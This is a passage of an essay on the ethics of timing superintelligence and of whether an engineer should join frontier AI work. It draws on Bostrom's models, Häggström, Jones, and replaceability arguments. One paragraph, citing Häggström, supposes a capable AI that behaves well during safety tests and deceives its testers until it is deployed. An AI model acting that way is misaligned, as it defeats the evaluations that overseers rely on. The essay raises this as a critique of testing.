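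In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to pause for a few months or years once AGI becomes possible. A month's pause then improves safety more than a month's delay now. If people could also choose how quickly to reach AGI, it would often be best to speed up. In one case where AGI would normally arrive in five years, the best plan is to launch it after 1.3 years.

On Bostrom's person-affecting analysis, the engineer with the offer of a pre-training job could do good by helping to build the next model, even if deploying it immediately would be reckless. But if competition or commercial pressure prevented the pause, the engineer would have helped to bring the danger forward without gaining any of the extra safety. Bostrom expects leaders to have more control over the pause than over how soon AGI arrives, though he notes that any company's lead is only a few months and that badly designed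 pauses could backfire.

His last model replaces a fixed date with a series of safety tests. The developers don't know how dangerous the system is, so they test it each time their work has reduced the risk by a fifth. A system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe fails each test 20% of the time. They launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it fails. The tests separate very dangerous systems from promising ones, but are poor at telling a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

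Even such modest tests might be unreliable. The mathematician Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, argues that testing a dangerous system is useful only if the system isn't deceiving the people who run the test. A sufficiently capable AI could behave well until it is deployed. In Bostrom's model, a more dangerous system is more likely to fail a test, but a system that was dangerous because it was good at deception might be more likely to pass, which would make developers more confident as the danger grew.

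### What future generations add

Bostrom had considered delay from the impersonal view in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). Advanced technology could allow enormous numbers of people to live happily across the reachable universe, so each year of delay prevents a vast number of good lives. He still concluded that utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible, should prioritize making technological development safe over making it fast, because extinction would lose the entire future and a delay only a small part of it.

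Suppose that humanity could flourish for 100 million years if it survived the next century. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth as much as an extra million years of flourishing. A delay of ten years or even a thousand is tiny by comparison. Bostrom writes in a note to the 2026 paper that even very long delays can in theory be best from the impersonal view if they make extinction less likely.

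If only humanity's survival matters, m₀ in the timing formula becomes the yearly chance that something other than AI, such as an engineered pandemic, wipes people out, and m₁ becomes zero. If that chance is 1 in 1,000 and r is still 0.1, the right time to launch is when the risk from AI has fallen to about 1%. A starting risk of 20% would then mean waiting 30 years, compared with 3.5 months in Bostrom's person-affecting model.

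If other threats had a 1% chance of causing extinction each year, the launch threshold would rise to 9%, and the wait from a starting risk of 20% would fall to about eight years. The 30-year figure also assumes that safety would improve steadily for three decades, which Bostrom's later model suggests is unlikely.

At today's death rate, nearly two billion people would die during a 30-year wait. The impersonal view counts their interests but allows those of possible future people to outweigh them. Some critics find this unacceptable, arguing that if potential people have real moral weight, there are so many of them that the interests of everyone alive today become negligible. Defenders can reply that the person-affecting view has an equally disturbing implication: if everyone alive became infertile but lived happily to the end, the loss of all later generations would not in itself be bad.

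Another objection is that the impersonal view, even if correct, does not support delay. A superintelligence that killed everyone might go on to build its own civilisation, whereas an asteroid that did so might leave none. If that civilisation's members were conscious and had good lives, much of the future's value would survive, though not for humans. On this argument, the usual case for delaying AI depends on an unstated assumption that human lives matter more than other lives, or that AI systems would be unconscious or have worse values. Proponents of the objection say that advocates of delay rarely defend these assumptions.

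Advocates of delay can answer that nobody knows whether such a civilisation would contain anything of value. An AI that wiped out humanity would have shown that its values were very different from ours, and it might fill the universe with things that matter to nobody. Even a substantial chance that the AI civilisation would be valuable would not change the conclusion. If there were an even chance that AI successors would be as valuable as human ones, preventing extinction would be worth half as much, and in the earlier example one percentage point of safety would still justify a delay of up to half a million years. The case for delay weakens seriously only for someone who expects the AI civilisation to be about as good as ours. That person would still have to count the deaths of eight billion people, but would weigh them against the lives lost to delay, much as in Bostrom's person-affecting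 model.

### Economic growth and the value of survival

In *The AI Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2024) asks a similar question about growth: when should society continue rapid AI progress, and when should it stop? Markus' Academy (2023), a Princeton lecture series, summarises two models in which a planner acting for society decides whether to use AI. In the version Bostrom describes, AI makes the economy grow faster but carries the same risk of extinction every year, and the planner decides how long to keep using it.

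The answer depends on how much people value extra income once they are rich. Suppose, for illustration, that AI makes incomes grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance of causing extinction each year, and that a year of life at today's income is worth five times that income. If every doubling of income improves life by the same amount, the first year's growth makes life about 2% better, which outweighs the 1% risk. As life gets better, each year's growth becomes a smaller proportional improvement, and after 50 years it only equals the risk. By then, people would be almost 150 times richer if they survived, but the cumulative chance of extinction would be 39%.

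If the technology is the same but each doubling of income adds only half as much well-being as the one before, the planner should stop after six years, with a cumulative risk of about 6%. People who already live well have little reason to risk their lives for more income, which suggests that the richest countries should be the most cautious about AI if growth is all it offers.

Bostrom reports that the planner in Jones's model accepts much more risk if AI also reduces mortality, because extra goods matter less to people as they get richer, while an extra year of life remains valuable. The economic case for taking large risks therefore depends on the same medical predictions as Bostrom's argument, and someone who doubts that AI will greatly extend life has reason to be wary of both.

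Besides continuing or stopping, Jones's planner could pause AI development or spend money on safety. In a post that extends the model, Houlden (2024) adds growth from sources other than AI and allows for a pause to make AI safer. Corrected code from August 2025 shows that pausing is the best choice for some parameter values. Jones's lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025) list a further paper on how much society should spend to reduce AI's existential risk. Bostrom's table gives some idea of what such spending could achieve. With a starting risk of 50%, raising the yearly fall in risk from 10% to 50% would shorten the wait from 9.4 years to 3.9 and lower the risk at launch from 19% to about 3%.

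### Is life expectancy the right measure?

One commenter on Bostrom's paper pointed out that a 97% chance that everyone dies has the same effect on life expectancy as a plan to kill 97% of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. The commenter argued that almost everyone would find the plan horrifying. Risking everyone's death might be even worse, since the plan's survivors could have descendants. Similarly, a 19% chance of extinction corresponds to the certain deaths of about 1.5 billion people.

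Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when launching would increase life expectancy, and that calling a 97% risk "acceptable" would be misleading. He added that killing a random group of people may be worse than letting technological progress continue, even if the numbers are the same. The killing would also leave some people with vastly longer lives than others, whereas everyone would share the same fate in the gamble of launching AI.

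The two cases do differ in inequality. The point about killing is weaker, because a company that launches a system it believes could kill everyone is doing more than letting progress continue. By denying that 97% is acceptable, Bostrom also concedes that an action can greatly increase life expectancy and still be wrong, which is much of what the critic wanted to show.

Häggström gives a smaller example, in which a taxi driver offers to jump the gap in a rising drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing you and your family. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström thinks AI developers have even more reason to hold back, since they could kill billions of people, don't know how likely that is, and haven't asked for permission.

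Bostrom's surgery analogy is an answer to this kind of case, although Häggström's paper came first. The passengers would lose only five minutes by waiting. If one of them were having a heart attack and the hospital were across the bridge, taking a 1% risk might be reasonable. The taxi example shows that a small risk of death can outweigh a small benefit, but the benefits of superintelligence might be very large.

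Risks accumulate, which is a more serious problem for the models. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest chance of extinction from AI that a person would accept their "Faust parameter", and has said that he would accept 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a limit separately to each new AI model. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 of them. Bostrom's calculations assume a single launch, though he recognises that superintelligence may arrive through many smaller steps. A threshold of 19% therefore has to cover the combined risk of all those steps, including those taken by rival companies.

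### Consent and concern for others

A patient normally decides whether to have an operation. Häggström's main complaint in *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom's paper, is that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Häggström asks for informed support from a solid majority of the world's population. He doesn't demand that every person agree, because that would amount to a ban. His earlier paper recognises that giving each individual a veto would also have blocked much of the technology that made people richer.

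Bostrom had answered a similar objection in the comments on his paper. He wrote that the patient presumably makes the final decision but can still benefit from an analysis of the risks. Similarly, one can study which launch date would be best for people without deciding who should choose it. This is a good defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't show that a company may act on the result, because imposing a risk on people may wrong them even if it improves their prospects.

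If people did get to choose, they might not choose as Bostrom's models suggest. Häggström expects that most people would be appalled to be asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for a thousand-year life, and even more appalled by an answer of 20%. Some of that reaction could come from unfamiliarity with the idea of living so long. But as the researcher Jan Kulveit noted in the comments, people also care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. They want their children to be happy and the world to go on.

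Bostrom thinks people's concerns for their relatives roughly cancel out, since a grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while a young person might want an earlier one to save a parent. This argument covers only relatives who are already alive. People who hope for great-grandchildren, or want human culture to survive, have a further reason for caution that isn't offset by anyone's wish to save a parent. Bostrom accepts that people have such preferences but says they belong in a separate analysis of extinction risk.

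People disagree about how strong these preferences are. Governments spend far more on current citizens than on distant generations, and Bostrom argues that voters are closer to the person-affecting view than to one that counts all possible people equally. Another commenter replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding whether there are any.

Bostrom's general answer is that the person-affecting view is only one part of ethics. He doesn't claim that it is correct, but thinks it may deserve some influence alongside other views, like one party in a parliament. Häggström calls this a motte-and-bailey tactic, in which a writer promotes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. The criticism has some force, because Bostrom describes surgery as "the appropriate analogy" without adding that this holds only on one moral view. But he also says in the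 paper that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and he has admitted that people may quote it as if it did.

The person-affecting view may be only part of ethics, so one commenter combined it with concern for later generations by supposing that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy to make the future safer. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best wait if only people now alive count is about eight months, which gives them a life expectancy of 1,120 years. Giving up 10% of that leaves about 1,008 years and extends the wait to 11 years, by which time the risk has fallen to about 6%. The loss would be uneven, because in Bostrom's model about a quarter of the people alive today would die during those 11 years, while the rest would still have a good chance of living for centuries.

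## Does refusing matter if others will do the work?

In Bostrom's models, somebody can choose when superintelligence arrives, but an engineer with a job offer can only choose whether to take the job. If the next applicant is just as good, superintelligence will arrive at about the same time either way, so refusing will neither delay a cure nor make anyone safer.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this defence in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). In his example, a scientist takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if the country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else would take the job if he didn't. Glover points out that the same defence would excuse almost any terrible job, since somebody will always agree to be a contract killer. Most people therefore find it hard to take seriously,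 but it is hard to refute, especially for consequentialists, who judge acts by their consequences.

Glover separates "someone else will do it" from "my share is too small to matter". An AI engineer who makes the first argument thinks AI would arrive just as soon without them, while one who makes the second admits that their work brings AI closer but thinks the amount is negligible.

### Is one person's share too small to count?

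Glover tests the idea of a negligible share with a story about bandits. A hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. Some of them have moral doubts before the next raid, so this time each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No villager can notice the loss of a single bean, so no bandit noticeably harms anyone, but the villagers go just as hungry.

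Glover concludes that when harm comes in degrees, each contributor causes a fraction of it, so if a hundred acts together do a noticeable harm, each does a hundredth of it. He calls this the principle of divisibility. It doesn't apply to an election, where a vote that leaves the winner unchanged has no effect on the result. AI research is more like Glover's example of the beans, because thousands of people each speed it up a little. The probability of extinction can rise a little at a time, even though extinction itself either happens or doesn't.

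*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) describes five mistakes in "moral mathematics", one of which is ignoring tiny chances. A nuclear engineer might sensibly ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but not the same chance of killing a million. Small risks also add up when people take them many times. If each of a reactor's many components had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day, and designers ignored all such chances, there would soon be a catastrophe. By the same arithmetic, a researcher who raises the probability of human extinction by one in a million causes 8,000 deaths in expectation (8 billion people multiplied by one in a million).

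Progress may also come in jumps. A company releases its models on particular dates, and most resignations probably don't change any of them. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, discusses a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25. Only every 25th purchase triggers an order for another crate. A customer who doesn't know how many chickens the butcher has sold therefore has a 1 in 25 chance of causing farmers to raise and kill 25 more, an average of one chicken per purchase. Similarly, if a resignation had a 1 in 320 chance of delaying a model by a week, and otherwise no effect, the expected delay would be about half an hour.

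The philosopher Julia Nefsky doubts that expected values solve the problem so easily. One of her reasons, according to the blog post *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), comes from the philosopher Mark Budolfson. People may know enough about the slack in a supply chain to be confident that they are far from any threshold. If a shop throws away unsold chickens every night, one fewer sale may be very unlikely to change its order. A company with more good engineers than it has computing power for their experiments could likewise lose one without delaying its research. This is a good objection to using the average when better information is available. But that information can also show that a person matters more than average, for example if a training run cannot continue until their team fixes a fault.

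Nefsky also denies that every collective harm has a threshold. In *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, she adapts a case of Parfit's in which a thousand torturers each turn a dial by one notch. The victim can't feel the difference between any two neighbouring settings, but is in agony by the end. Kagan holds that some individual acts must make a difference even in cases like this, but Nefsky thinks none has to. *What Is the Point of Helping?* sides with Nefsky and calls Kagan's approach untenable.

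The disagreement matters less for AI, because the harm from a delay falls on particular people instead of being spread as a tiny amount of pain over eight billion. If a cure arrives half an hour late, some people die who would otherwise have lived. So if one researcher's contribution changes the date AI arrives, it isn't too small to count. According to the replacement argument, it doesn't change the date, because someone else would do the same work.

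### What happens to the empty post

Parfit's view of how to measure a contribution supports the argument that someone else will do the work. Suppose that four people standing on a platform can raise a lift and save a hundred trapped miners. A fifth person could join them or go elsewhere and save ten people alone. The other four would save the miners anyway, so by joining them the fifth person would save nobody and let ten people die, even though an equal share of the credit would be twenty lives. Parfit concludes that people should judge a contribution by the difference it makes to the outcome. By this measure, an engineer on a team that builds a dangerous model is responsible only for the danger that wouldn't have existed without that engineer.

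MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, applies this to jobs. A charity doctor who saves ten lives a week adds only one if the next candidate would have saved nine. By the same reasoning, an engineer at a petrochemical company adds to carbon emissions only if the company emits more than it would with somebody else in the post. MacAskill argues that someone who would give away much of a high salary may therefore do better to take such a job than a harmless one that pays less. He doesn't extend this argument to being a hit man or a concentration camp guard.

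The comparison with the next candidate is incomplete, because that person usually has a job already. Todd (2012) argues in *Which ethical careers make a difference?* that taking or refusing a post sets off a chain of replacements, and that the effects of every step should be counted. Suppose an engineer turns down the pre-training job and leaves AI. A researcher from a rival company takes the job, the rival hires from a start-up, the start-up hires from a university, and the university hires someone new to the field. If each replacement does 95% as much as the person they replace, each of the four employers loses only 5% of a researcher's output, but the field as a whole loses 20%.

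The loss would be larger if the chain ended with an empty post, which is more likely when few people have the skills. The refusal could also draw someone from safety into capabilities, if one of the people who moved had been doing safety research. The refuser's next job matters too. Glover notes that a scientist who cares about the public good can turn down weapons work and look for something useful, while the other applicants are probably less interested in doing so.

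80,000 Hours, which MacAskill and Todd co-founded, later decided that it had overstated the argument's importance. Its article *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015) says that nobody should be confident of having little effect without a detailed study of the job. It suggests asking employers what they would do if they couldn't hire you, and adds that people who suit a job well are probably hard to replace.

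This makes the argument weakest for the researchers companies most want. If several companies are competing to hire someone, they evidently don't think the next candidate is as good. A long list of applicants is poor evidence that they are wrong, because it shows how many people want the job but very little about how well the second-best would do it. An ordinary engineer on a large team is more likely to be replaceable, though the field may still lose more from the chain of replacements than the employer does.

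The replacement could also be an AI system, since current systems can probably do part of a capabilities researcher's job. The more of the work AI does, the less progress depends on human researchers as a group. But any one researcher could become easier or harder to replace. Testing a new training method can take a lot of computing power. If AI can produce far more ideas than a company has the computing power to test, people who are unusually good at choosing between them could become harder to replace, while those who mostly write code could become easier to replace.

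### One departure in numbers

A simple model gives an idea of the size of one person's effect. Suppose that N equally productive researchers work on frontier AI, and that one of them leaves for T years. Let R be the share of that person's output that replacements make up across the whole field. Let e be the output elasticity, which is the percentage change in the speed of progress when the number of researchers changes by 1%. The delay is then approximately

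delay = T × e × (1 − R) / N

Suppose, for illustration, that the field has 5,000 researchers, the elasticity is 0.5, and replacement is 80%, as in the chain of four employers. The elasticity is below 1 because progress also depends on computing power and data, so halving the number of researchers wouldn't halve the speed of progress. With these values, one departure removes 0.004% of the field's research effort and slows progress by 0.002%, a delay of about 32 minutes over three years.

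At 170,000 deaths a day, a 32-minute delay would lead to at most about 3,700 additional deaths, or about 190 after applying the illustrative discounts used earlier to estimate the harm from delay.

The delay also gives safety research 32 more minutes. Suppose, as in one of Bostrom's cases, that each year of research lowers the risk of catastrophe by a tenth of its current level. If the risk is 50%, a year's delay lowers it by about five percentage points, and 32 minutes lowers it by about three chances in a million. With eight billion people alive, the 32-minute delay saves 24,000 lives in expectation, or 2,400 if the risk is 5%. The table repeats the calculation for other rates of replacement.

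| Replacement | Delay over three years | Lives lost, ceiling | Lives lost, illustration | Lives saved, 50% risk | Lives saved, 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 hours 38 minutes | 18,600 | 930 | 120,000 | 12,000 |
| 80% | 32 minutes | 3,700 | 190 | 24,000 | 2,400 |
| 98% | 3 minutes | 370 | 19 | 2,400 | 240 |

Raising the replacement rate from zero to 98% divides both the lives saved by a delay and the lives lost to it by fifty, so it doesn't change which is larger. At a risk of 50%, more than six times as many lives are saved as lost, even at the ceiling. At a risk of 5%, more lives are lost than saved at the ceiling, but with the illustrative discounts, about 13 times as many are saved as lost. To judge whether a delay would do more good than harm, a researcher therefore has to estimate the risk, the medical benefits and the speed of safety research.

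Critics say that refusing leads to deaths by delaying cures, and also that it achieves nothing because others will do the work. The first claim requires the replacement rate, the share of a refuser's work that others would do, to be well below 100%, while the second requires it to be close to 100%. A critic has to use the same rate for both claims. At 80%, refusing leads to some deaths but also improves safety somewhat. At 100%, it does neither, so the refuser isn't responsible for delaying any cures.

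Replaceability affects how much a person should give up to refuse. If leaving a job would mean years without work, it matters whether the delay is three hours or three minutes. But even the smallest effects in the table are large by ordinary standards. With 98% replacement and a 5% risk, refusing would save an expected 240 lives, more than most doctors could hope to save in three years.

The calculation assumes that safety research doesn't slow down when capabilities research does. If researchers learn most about safety by studying the newest models, delaying those models also delays some of the safety work, and the lives saved are fewer than the number in the table.

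### When the replacement is less careful

The benefit and the harm of refusing shrink together only if the engineer and the replacement differ solely in how much they get done. One might also be more careful, which can change the danger without changing when the benefits arrive. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a man called George, who opposes chemical weapons but is offered a job researching them. If George refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research with much more enthusiasm. Williams thought George's integrity gave him a strong reason to refuse anyway, though someone who cared only about the number of weapons would tell him to accept.

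MacAskill's real-life example is Oskar Schindler, who ran factories for the Nazis, deliberately made them less efficient than another manager would have, and used the profits to save 1,200 Jews. Almost everyone admires him for this. His case shows that working for a terrible organisation can be right. But Schindler had unusual control over what his factories produced, and a junior engineer who improves training code may have no comparable way to make a model safer.

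The model gives a rough estimate of how much extra care would outweigh the benefit of delay. If the risk of catastrophe is 50%, an engineer who refuses lowers it by about three in a million through delay. If the engineer would instead lower it by four in a million by working more carefully than the replacement, refusing makes a catastrophe slightly more likely. At a risk of 5%, the delay lowers the risk by only 0.3 in a million, so less extra care would be enough. Nobody can measure differences this small. But someone who decides which safety tests an AI model must pass could easily have an effect larger than three in a million, and for that person the difference in care probably matters more than the delay.

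The difference can also favour refusing. A worried engineer who is exceptionally good at capabilities research may speed up AI a lot while having no say over safety, and the next applicant may be just as worried. Glover considers a scientist who takes the weapons job to do it badly, working just hard enough to avoid dismissal. He doubts that people can lie constantly at work without becoming less honest elsewhere. MacAskill accepts that colleagues may gradually change a person's values, and suggests public promises as a safeguard.

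### When one refusal affects others

The replacement argument takes other people's choices as fixed, but they may depend partly on what the refuser does. Glover points out that scientists who accept weapons work make that work a little more respectable among colleagues who value their opinion. Scientists who refuse on principle may make it less respectable, and they can campaign against it without looking like hypocrites. An applicant who fails to get the job has no such effect.

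Influence of this kind can build on itself in what Glover calls a spiral. When people sell a currency, others lose confidence in it and sell as well. Refusals could spread similarly if each one made the next easier. Glover admits that nobody can reliably predict when a spiral will start or how fast it will grow. He also says that side effects don't always favour refusing. An obscure scientist with a large family to support and no other job prospects might have little influence and a lot to lose.

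If refusals spread, the replacement rate for one person would be a poor guide to the rate for many. Suppose that 1,000 of the 5,000 researchers left. If their replacements still produced 80% as much as those who left, progress would fall about 22 days behind over three years. If companies had run out of suitable replacements, the delay would be nearly four months.

A longer delay increases both the lives lost to waiting and the safety gained, so extra departures don't by themselves change which is larger. They can change it if they affect something besides the speed of progress. A company that loses staff might test its models more strictly to keep the rest, and some of those who leave might move into safety research. The danger would then fall by more than it would from the delay alone.

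People often respond to "someone else will do it" by asking what would happen if everyone did the same. The philosopher David Lyons argued that this question adds nothing once all the relevant facts are included. Glover applies the point to the weapons scientist. If every qualified biologist accepted a weapons job whenever an equally qualified person would otherwise take it, the country would end up with the same weapons it would have had anyway. The answer changes only if we ignore what other people will actually do, and ignoring that can lead to disaster, for example if a country disarms while its enemies don't.

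Parfit tried another response in 1984. In his example, two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither gunman makes a difference to whether the man dies, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did wrong. Parfit said that each acts wrongly because together they cause the death. Nefsky asks why someone whose act has no effect on a harm should count as a member of the group that causes it.

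Parfit himself gave up the appeal to groups in a 1988 draft, *What We Together Do*, and looked instead at why each gunman expects the other to shoot. If they agreed to shoot beforehand, each made a difference by agreeing, because it made the other more likely to shoot. If they had no agreement, the right choice depends on the chance that the other will hold back. When holding back requires no sacrifice, it is right if there is the slightest chance that enough others will do the same, because it can't make things worse and might make them better. When it means giving something up, such as a salary or influence over safety, the chance has to be high enough to justify the loss.

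If others are certain to do the work whatever one person does, a lone refusal has no good effects. The blog post *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) accepts this and blames the people who do the work. Someone can still think the work is wrong regardless of its effects, just as it is wrong to shoot a person a hitman is about to kill.

AI researchers can rarely be certain that others would do the work if they refused. If 5,000 researchers each say that someone else would do it, they are mostly referring to one another. Each may be right about what would happen if they left alone, but the claim would stop being true if enough of them agreed to leave together.

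## Is there a duty to build AI, or a duty not to?

Two engineers could agree on how many people would die because of a delay and how much danger it would remove, and still disagree about whether to take a pre-training job. One might believe that people who can help cure diseases are obliged to, while the other might believe that nobody may endanger people who haven't agreed to it, even for a good cause.

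### The argument from medical research

In 2005 the philosopher John Harris argued that people have a moral duty to support medical research, and even to take part as research subjects. *Free Riders and Pious Sons* (Chan and Harris, 2008) defends this duty on grounds of rescue and fairness. Someone who could prevent serious harm by taking on a reasonable burden, and doesn't, is responsible for the harm. And since nearly everyone benefits from past research, nearly everyone should do their share to keep it going. Paying some tax may not be enough, just as someone who pays 50p for a £10 ride is still taking advantage of the other passengers.

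Harris was thinking of acts like giving a blood sample, but the argument seems to apply more strongly to people with rare skills. If a volunteer owes an hour to a study that might help a few patients, an engineer whose work could bring forward cures for many diseases seems to owe much more. Chan and Harris also deny that help matters less because it comes later; someone who knows a child is likely to drown in their pool tomorrow, for example, should put up a fence today.

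The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) makes a harsher claim in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, writing that any slowing of AI "will cost lives" and that the deaths AI would have prevented are "a form of murder". A writer for Fortune (2023) replied by asking about the lives AI might end, and whether anyone seriously wanted to slow AI in medicine. By 2026 many people did want to stop the training of larger general models, and stopping it would also slow some medical research. The lives AI might end are a bigger problem for Andreessen's argument. If failing to save people is murder, then releasing a system that kills them is surely murder too, and calling both murder doesn't help anyone choose between the two risks.

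### How much help do people owe?

Most people accept some duty to help others but think the helper has a lot of choice about how. Philosophers call this an imperfect duty. *Participation in biomedical research is an imperfect moral duty*, a reply to Harris, argues that duties of rescue and fairness leave people free to decide when, where and how they help. In an interview with 3:16 AM, *On Doing and Allowing Harm*, the philosopher Fiona Woollard gives the example of running a marathon for a life-saving charity. She has a good reason to run, and perhaps no strong reason not to, but nobody is entitled to make her justify staying at home. Similarly, an engineer who turns down an AI job to work on malaria vaccines hasn't failed in a duty to help.

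Chan and Harris say that other ways of helping don't cancel the duty to research. Someone who misses an appointment for a medical study because they stopped to pull a child out of a pond should still turn up the next day. That is reasonable when research takes an afternoon, but not when it takes a career, because an engineer who spends ten years on AI can't spend those years on malaria.

The helper's choice does have limits. A person standing beside a drowning child can't refuse to help on the grounds that they gave to charity last week. *Killing and Starving to Death* uses a similar case to argue that people owe distant strangers more than they think. A man who lets a starving child he could easily save die in the same room seems like a monster, and it is hard to see why distance should make people who let strangers starve so much better. If that is right, most people should do far more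 to help. But the engineer would then have a duty to do whatever work does the most good, and someone who expects AI to kill more people than it saves has no reason to think that building AI is that work.

Chan and Harris also accept that a duty to help must be in proportion to the helper's risks and burdens, so a bystander who can't swim may help a drowning person in another way. Frontier companies pay well, so the burden of the AI job is mostly moral. The engineer would spend years working on something they believe may kill everyone, including their own children. A critic might reply that this burden is small compared with the benefit of curing cancer.

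However, a duty to rescue people doesn't usually extend to methods that endanger others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes philosopher Frances Kamm's case of a driver who can get five people to hospital in time to save their lives only by running over someone in the road. It seems wrong to drive on, even though the five will die if the driver stops. Building AI is less clear-cut, because it might not kill anyone, and the people it endangers include the patients it might save.

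People also have a right to choose their occupation, so a gifted chemist may become a violinist. Harris compared taking part in research with jury service, which a state can make compulsory, but jury service usually lasts days or weeks. Andreessen has particular reason to respect this right, because he writes in the same manifesto that people do things for others out of love, money or force, and that societies have tried force and found that it works poorly. If he wants people to work for money, he can hardly call it murder when someone turns down a paid job.

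Chan and Harris also concede that when a swimmer is drowning, one person's rescue meets everyone's obligation. If equally good engineers are waiting to take a job, the work will get done, and someone who refuses it owes at most a fair share of the burden. It is hard to see much burden in a job that so many people want. Critics who say that others will do the work anyway have therefore given up most of the case for a duty to do it.

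### Killing and letting die

Andreessen treats failing to save people as a way of killing them, which conflicts with common sense. *Killing and letting die* (2001) points out that people who give nothing to famine relief may feel guilty but don't think of themselves as murderers. Philosophers call this the difference between doing harm (causing it) and allowing harm (failing to prevent it).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells two stories that James Rachels used in 1975 to argue that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Jones seems no better than Smith, even though he only let the boy die.

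Warren Quinn replied that the distinction concerns how much it takes to justify an act, and that neither Smith nor Jones has any justification. It takes less to justify the police entering a home than a neighbour breaking in, but an unjustified police raid is at least as bad as a burglary. Similarly, killing can need more justification than letting die even if the two are equally bad when unjustified. This reply suits the AI debate, where both sides have serious reasons for what they do. An engineer who refuses to build AI may be letting patients die, but does so to avoid endangering everyone, and Jones had no such reason.

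Quinn thought that killing needs more justification than letting someone die. Otherwise, others could kill a person whenever they stood to gain more than that person would lose, and the person's body would in effect belong to the community. Frances Howard-Snyder objected that Quinn could have made the same argument for any arbitrary set of rights, such as rights over the upper half of the body. Woollard tries to answer this objection by arguing that people's lives are their own only if they are both protected from harm and free from constant demands to help. If she is right, the engineer need not devote a career to finding cures for other people, and a company needs a very good reason to endanger other people's lives.

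In Philippa Foot's well-known account, people do harm when they start or sustain a harmful chain of events, and allow harm when they remove an obstacle to it or fail to step in. Cancer kills people whether or not an engineer works on AI, so an engineer who declines to do so at most fails to interrupt an existing chain. An engineer who helps build an AI that kills people has helped start a new one.

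Few people think killing someone to save others is always wrong. Many would allow a bystander to divert a runaway trolley away from five people, even though it will kill one person on the other track. But the bystander redirects a danger that already exists. A company that builds superintelligence is closer to Kamm's driver, because it adds a new danger to fight old ones.

### Declining, persuading and blocking

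People oppose AI development in at least three ways. Some decline to build AI, some try to persuade others not to build it, and some want laws to stop anyone from building it. Critics often condemn all these opponents together.

People who decline to help build AI withhold their own help. Even an engineer who resigns halfway through a project does this, although resigning is an action. In a case from Jeff McMahan, a man learns that his accountant, through a misunderstanding, is about to give away a tenth of the man's income to save people in a remote village, and he phones to stop it. He may be selfish, but he lets the villagers die rather than killing them. McMahan's explanation depends on who provided the aid, whether it needs more from that person and whether it has started to work. An engineer's future labour is the engineer's own, the project needs more of it, and it hasn't yet saved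 anyone.

Sabotage is different. In another of McMahan's cases, someone jumps from a burning building, a firefighter puts a net underneath, and the jumper's enemy pulls it away. The enemy kills the jumper. An engineer who secretly wrecked a working medical model built by colleagues would be more like the enemy than the man with the accountant.

Someone who persuades a thousand engineers to quit may delay cures far more than someone who only resigns. But each of those engineers freely chooses to withhold their own labour. The speaker's main obligation is to be honest and careful. If people die because the speaker exaggerated the danger of AI, the speaker is responsible for much of that harm, just as someone who lied to put donors off a famine charity would be.

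A law against training larger models would stop engineers who want to help from working towards treatments that patients would accept. Matthew Hanser treats "preventing people from being saved" as a separate moral category. He thinks it is worse than letting people die if the resources they need don't belong to whoever prevents the rescue. A company's computers and an engineer's labour usually wouldn't belong to the state, so a ban needs a stronger justification than a refusal to help. A ban still isn't murder, contrary to Andreessen's view, because its supporters don't want anyone to die.

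Such a justification may well exist. Governments already close factories that poison rivers, including factories that make medicine, because a factory's owners may not help some people by endangering others. In McMahan's original version of the burning building, the firefighter moves the net away from one falling person to catch five, which seems acceptable. Supporters of a ban could make a similar argument if the ban would remove a large risk to everyone. Unlike an engineer who declines a job, they would have to show that the danger is serious and that the ban would reduce it while holding back no more medicine than necessary.

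This affects the charge of inconsistency, which assumes that anyone whose refusal delays AI shares responsibility for the lost benefits. An engineer who only declines to work on AI can admit that some patients may die because it came later, and still deny having wronged them, as the violinist could. Someone who campaigns for a ban can't defend it by saying that nobody is obliged to work on AI. They have to argue that the extra safety is worth the lives lost, which is consistent if they believe it.

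### Risking other people's lives

The case for a duty not to build AI starts from consent. A company that releases a system it thinks might kill everyone puts eight billion people at risk without asking them. Even if the system harms no one, the company may have wronged them, as a drunk driver wrongs the pedestrians he endangers but doesn't hit.

This can't be a rule against all risk, because every driver endangers pedestrians without asking them. Häggström points out that even crossing a street has a minute chance of starting a global catastrophe, just as a wrong turn in Sarajevo helped start the First World War. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has suggested that people have a right not to be endangered by others, but that this right is overridden when the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to their own advantage. Driving roughly fits this description. Pedestrians benefit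 from ambulances and deliveries, drivers have to pass tests and obey speed limits, and insurers compensate the injured.

AI fits it less well. People might benefit enormously, but no rule guarantees them a share of the cures, and nobody could compensate anyone after extinction. Hansson also thinks informed consent requires a right to opt out, and nobody can opt out of living in a world with superintelligence. Häggström asks for majority support, which would have to come from elections in which AI risk is a central issue that voters understand.

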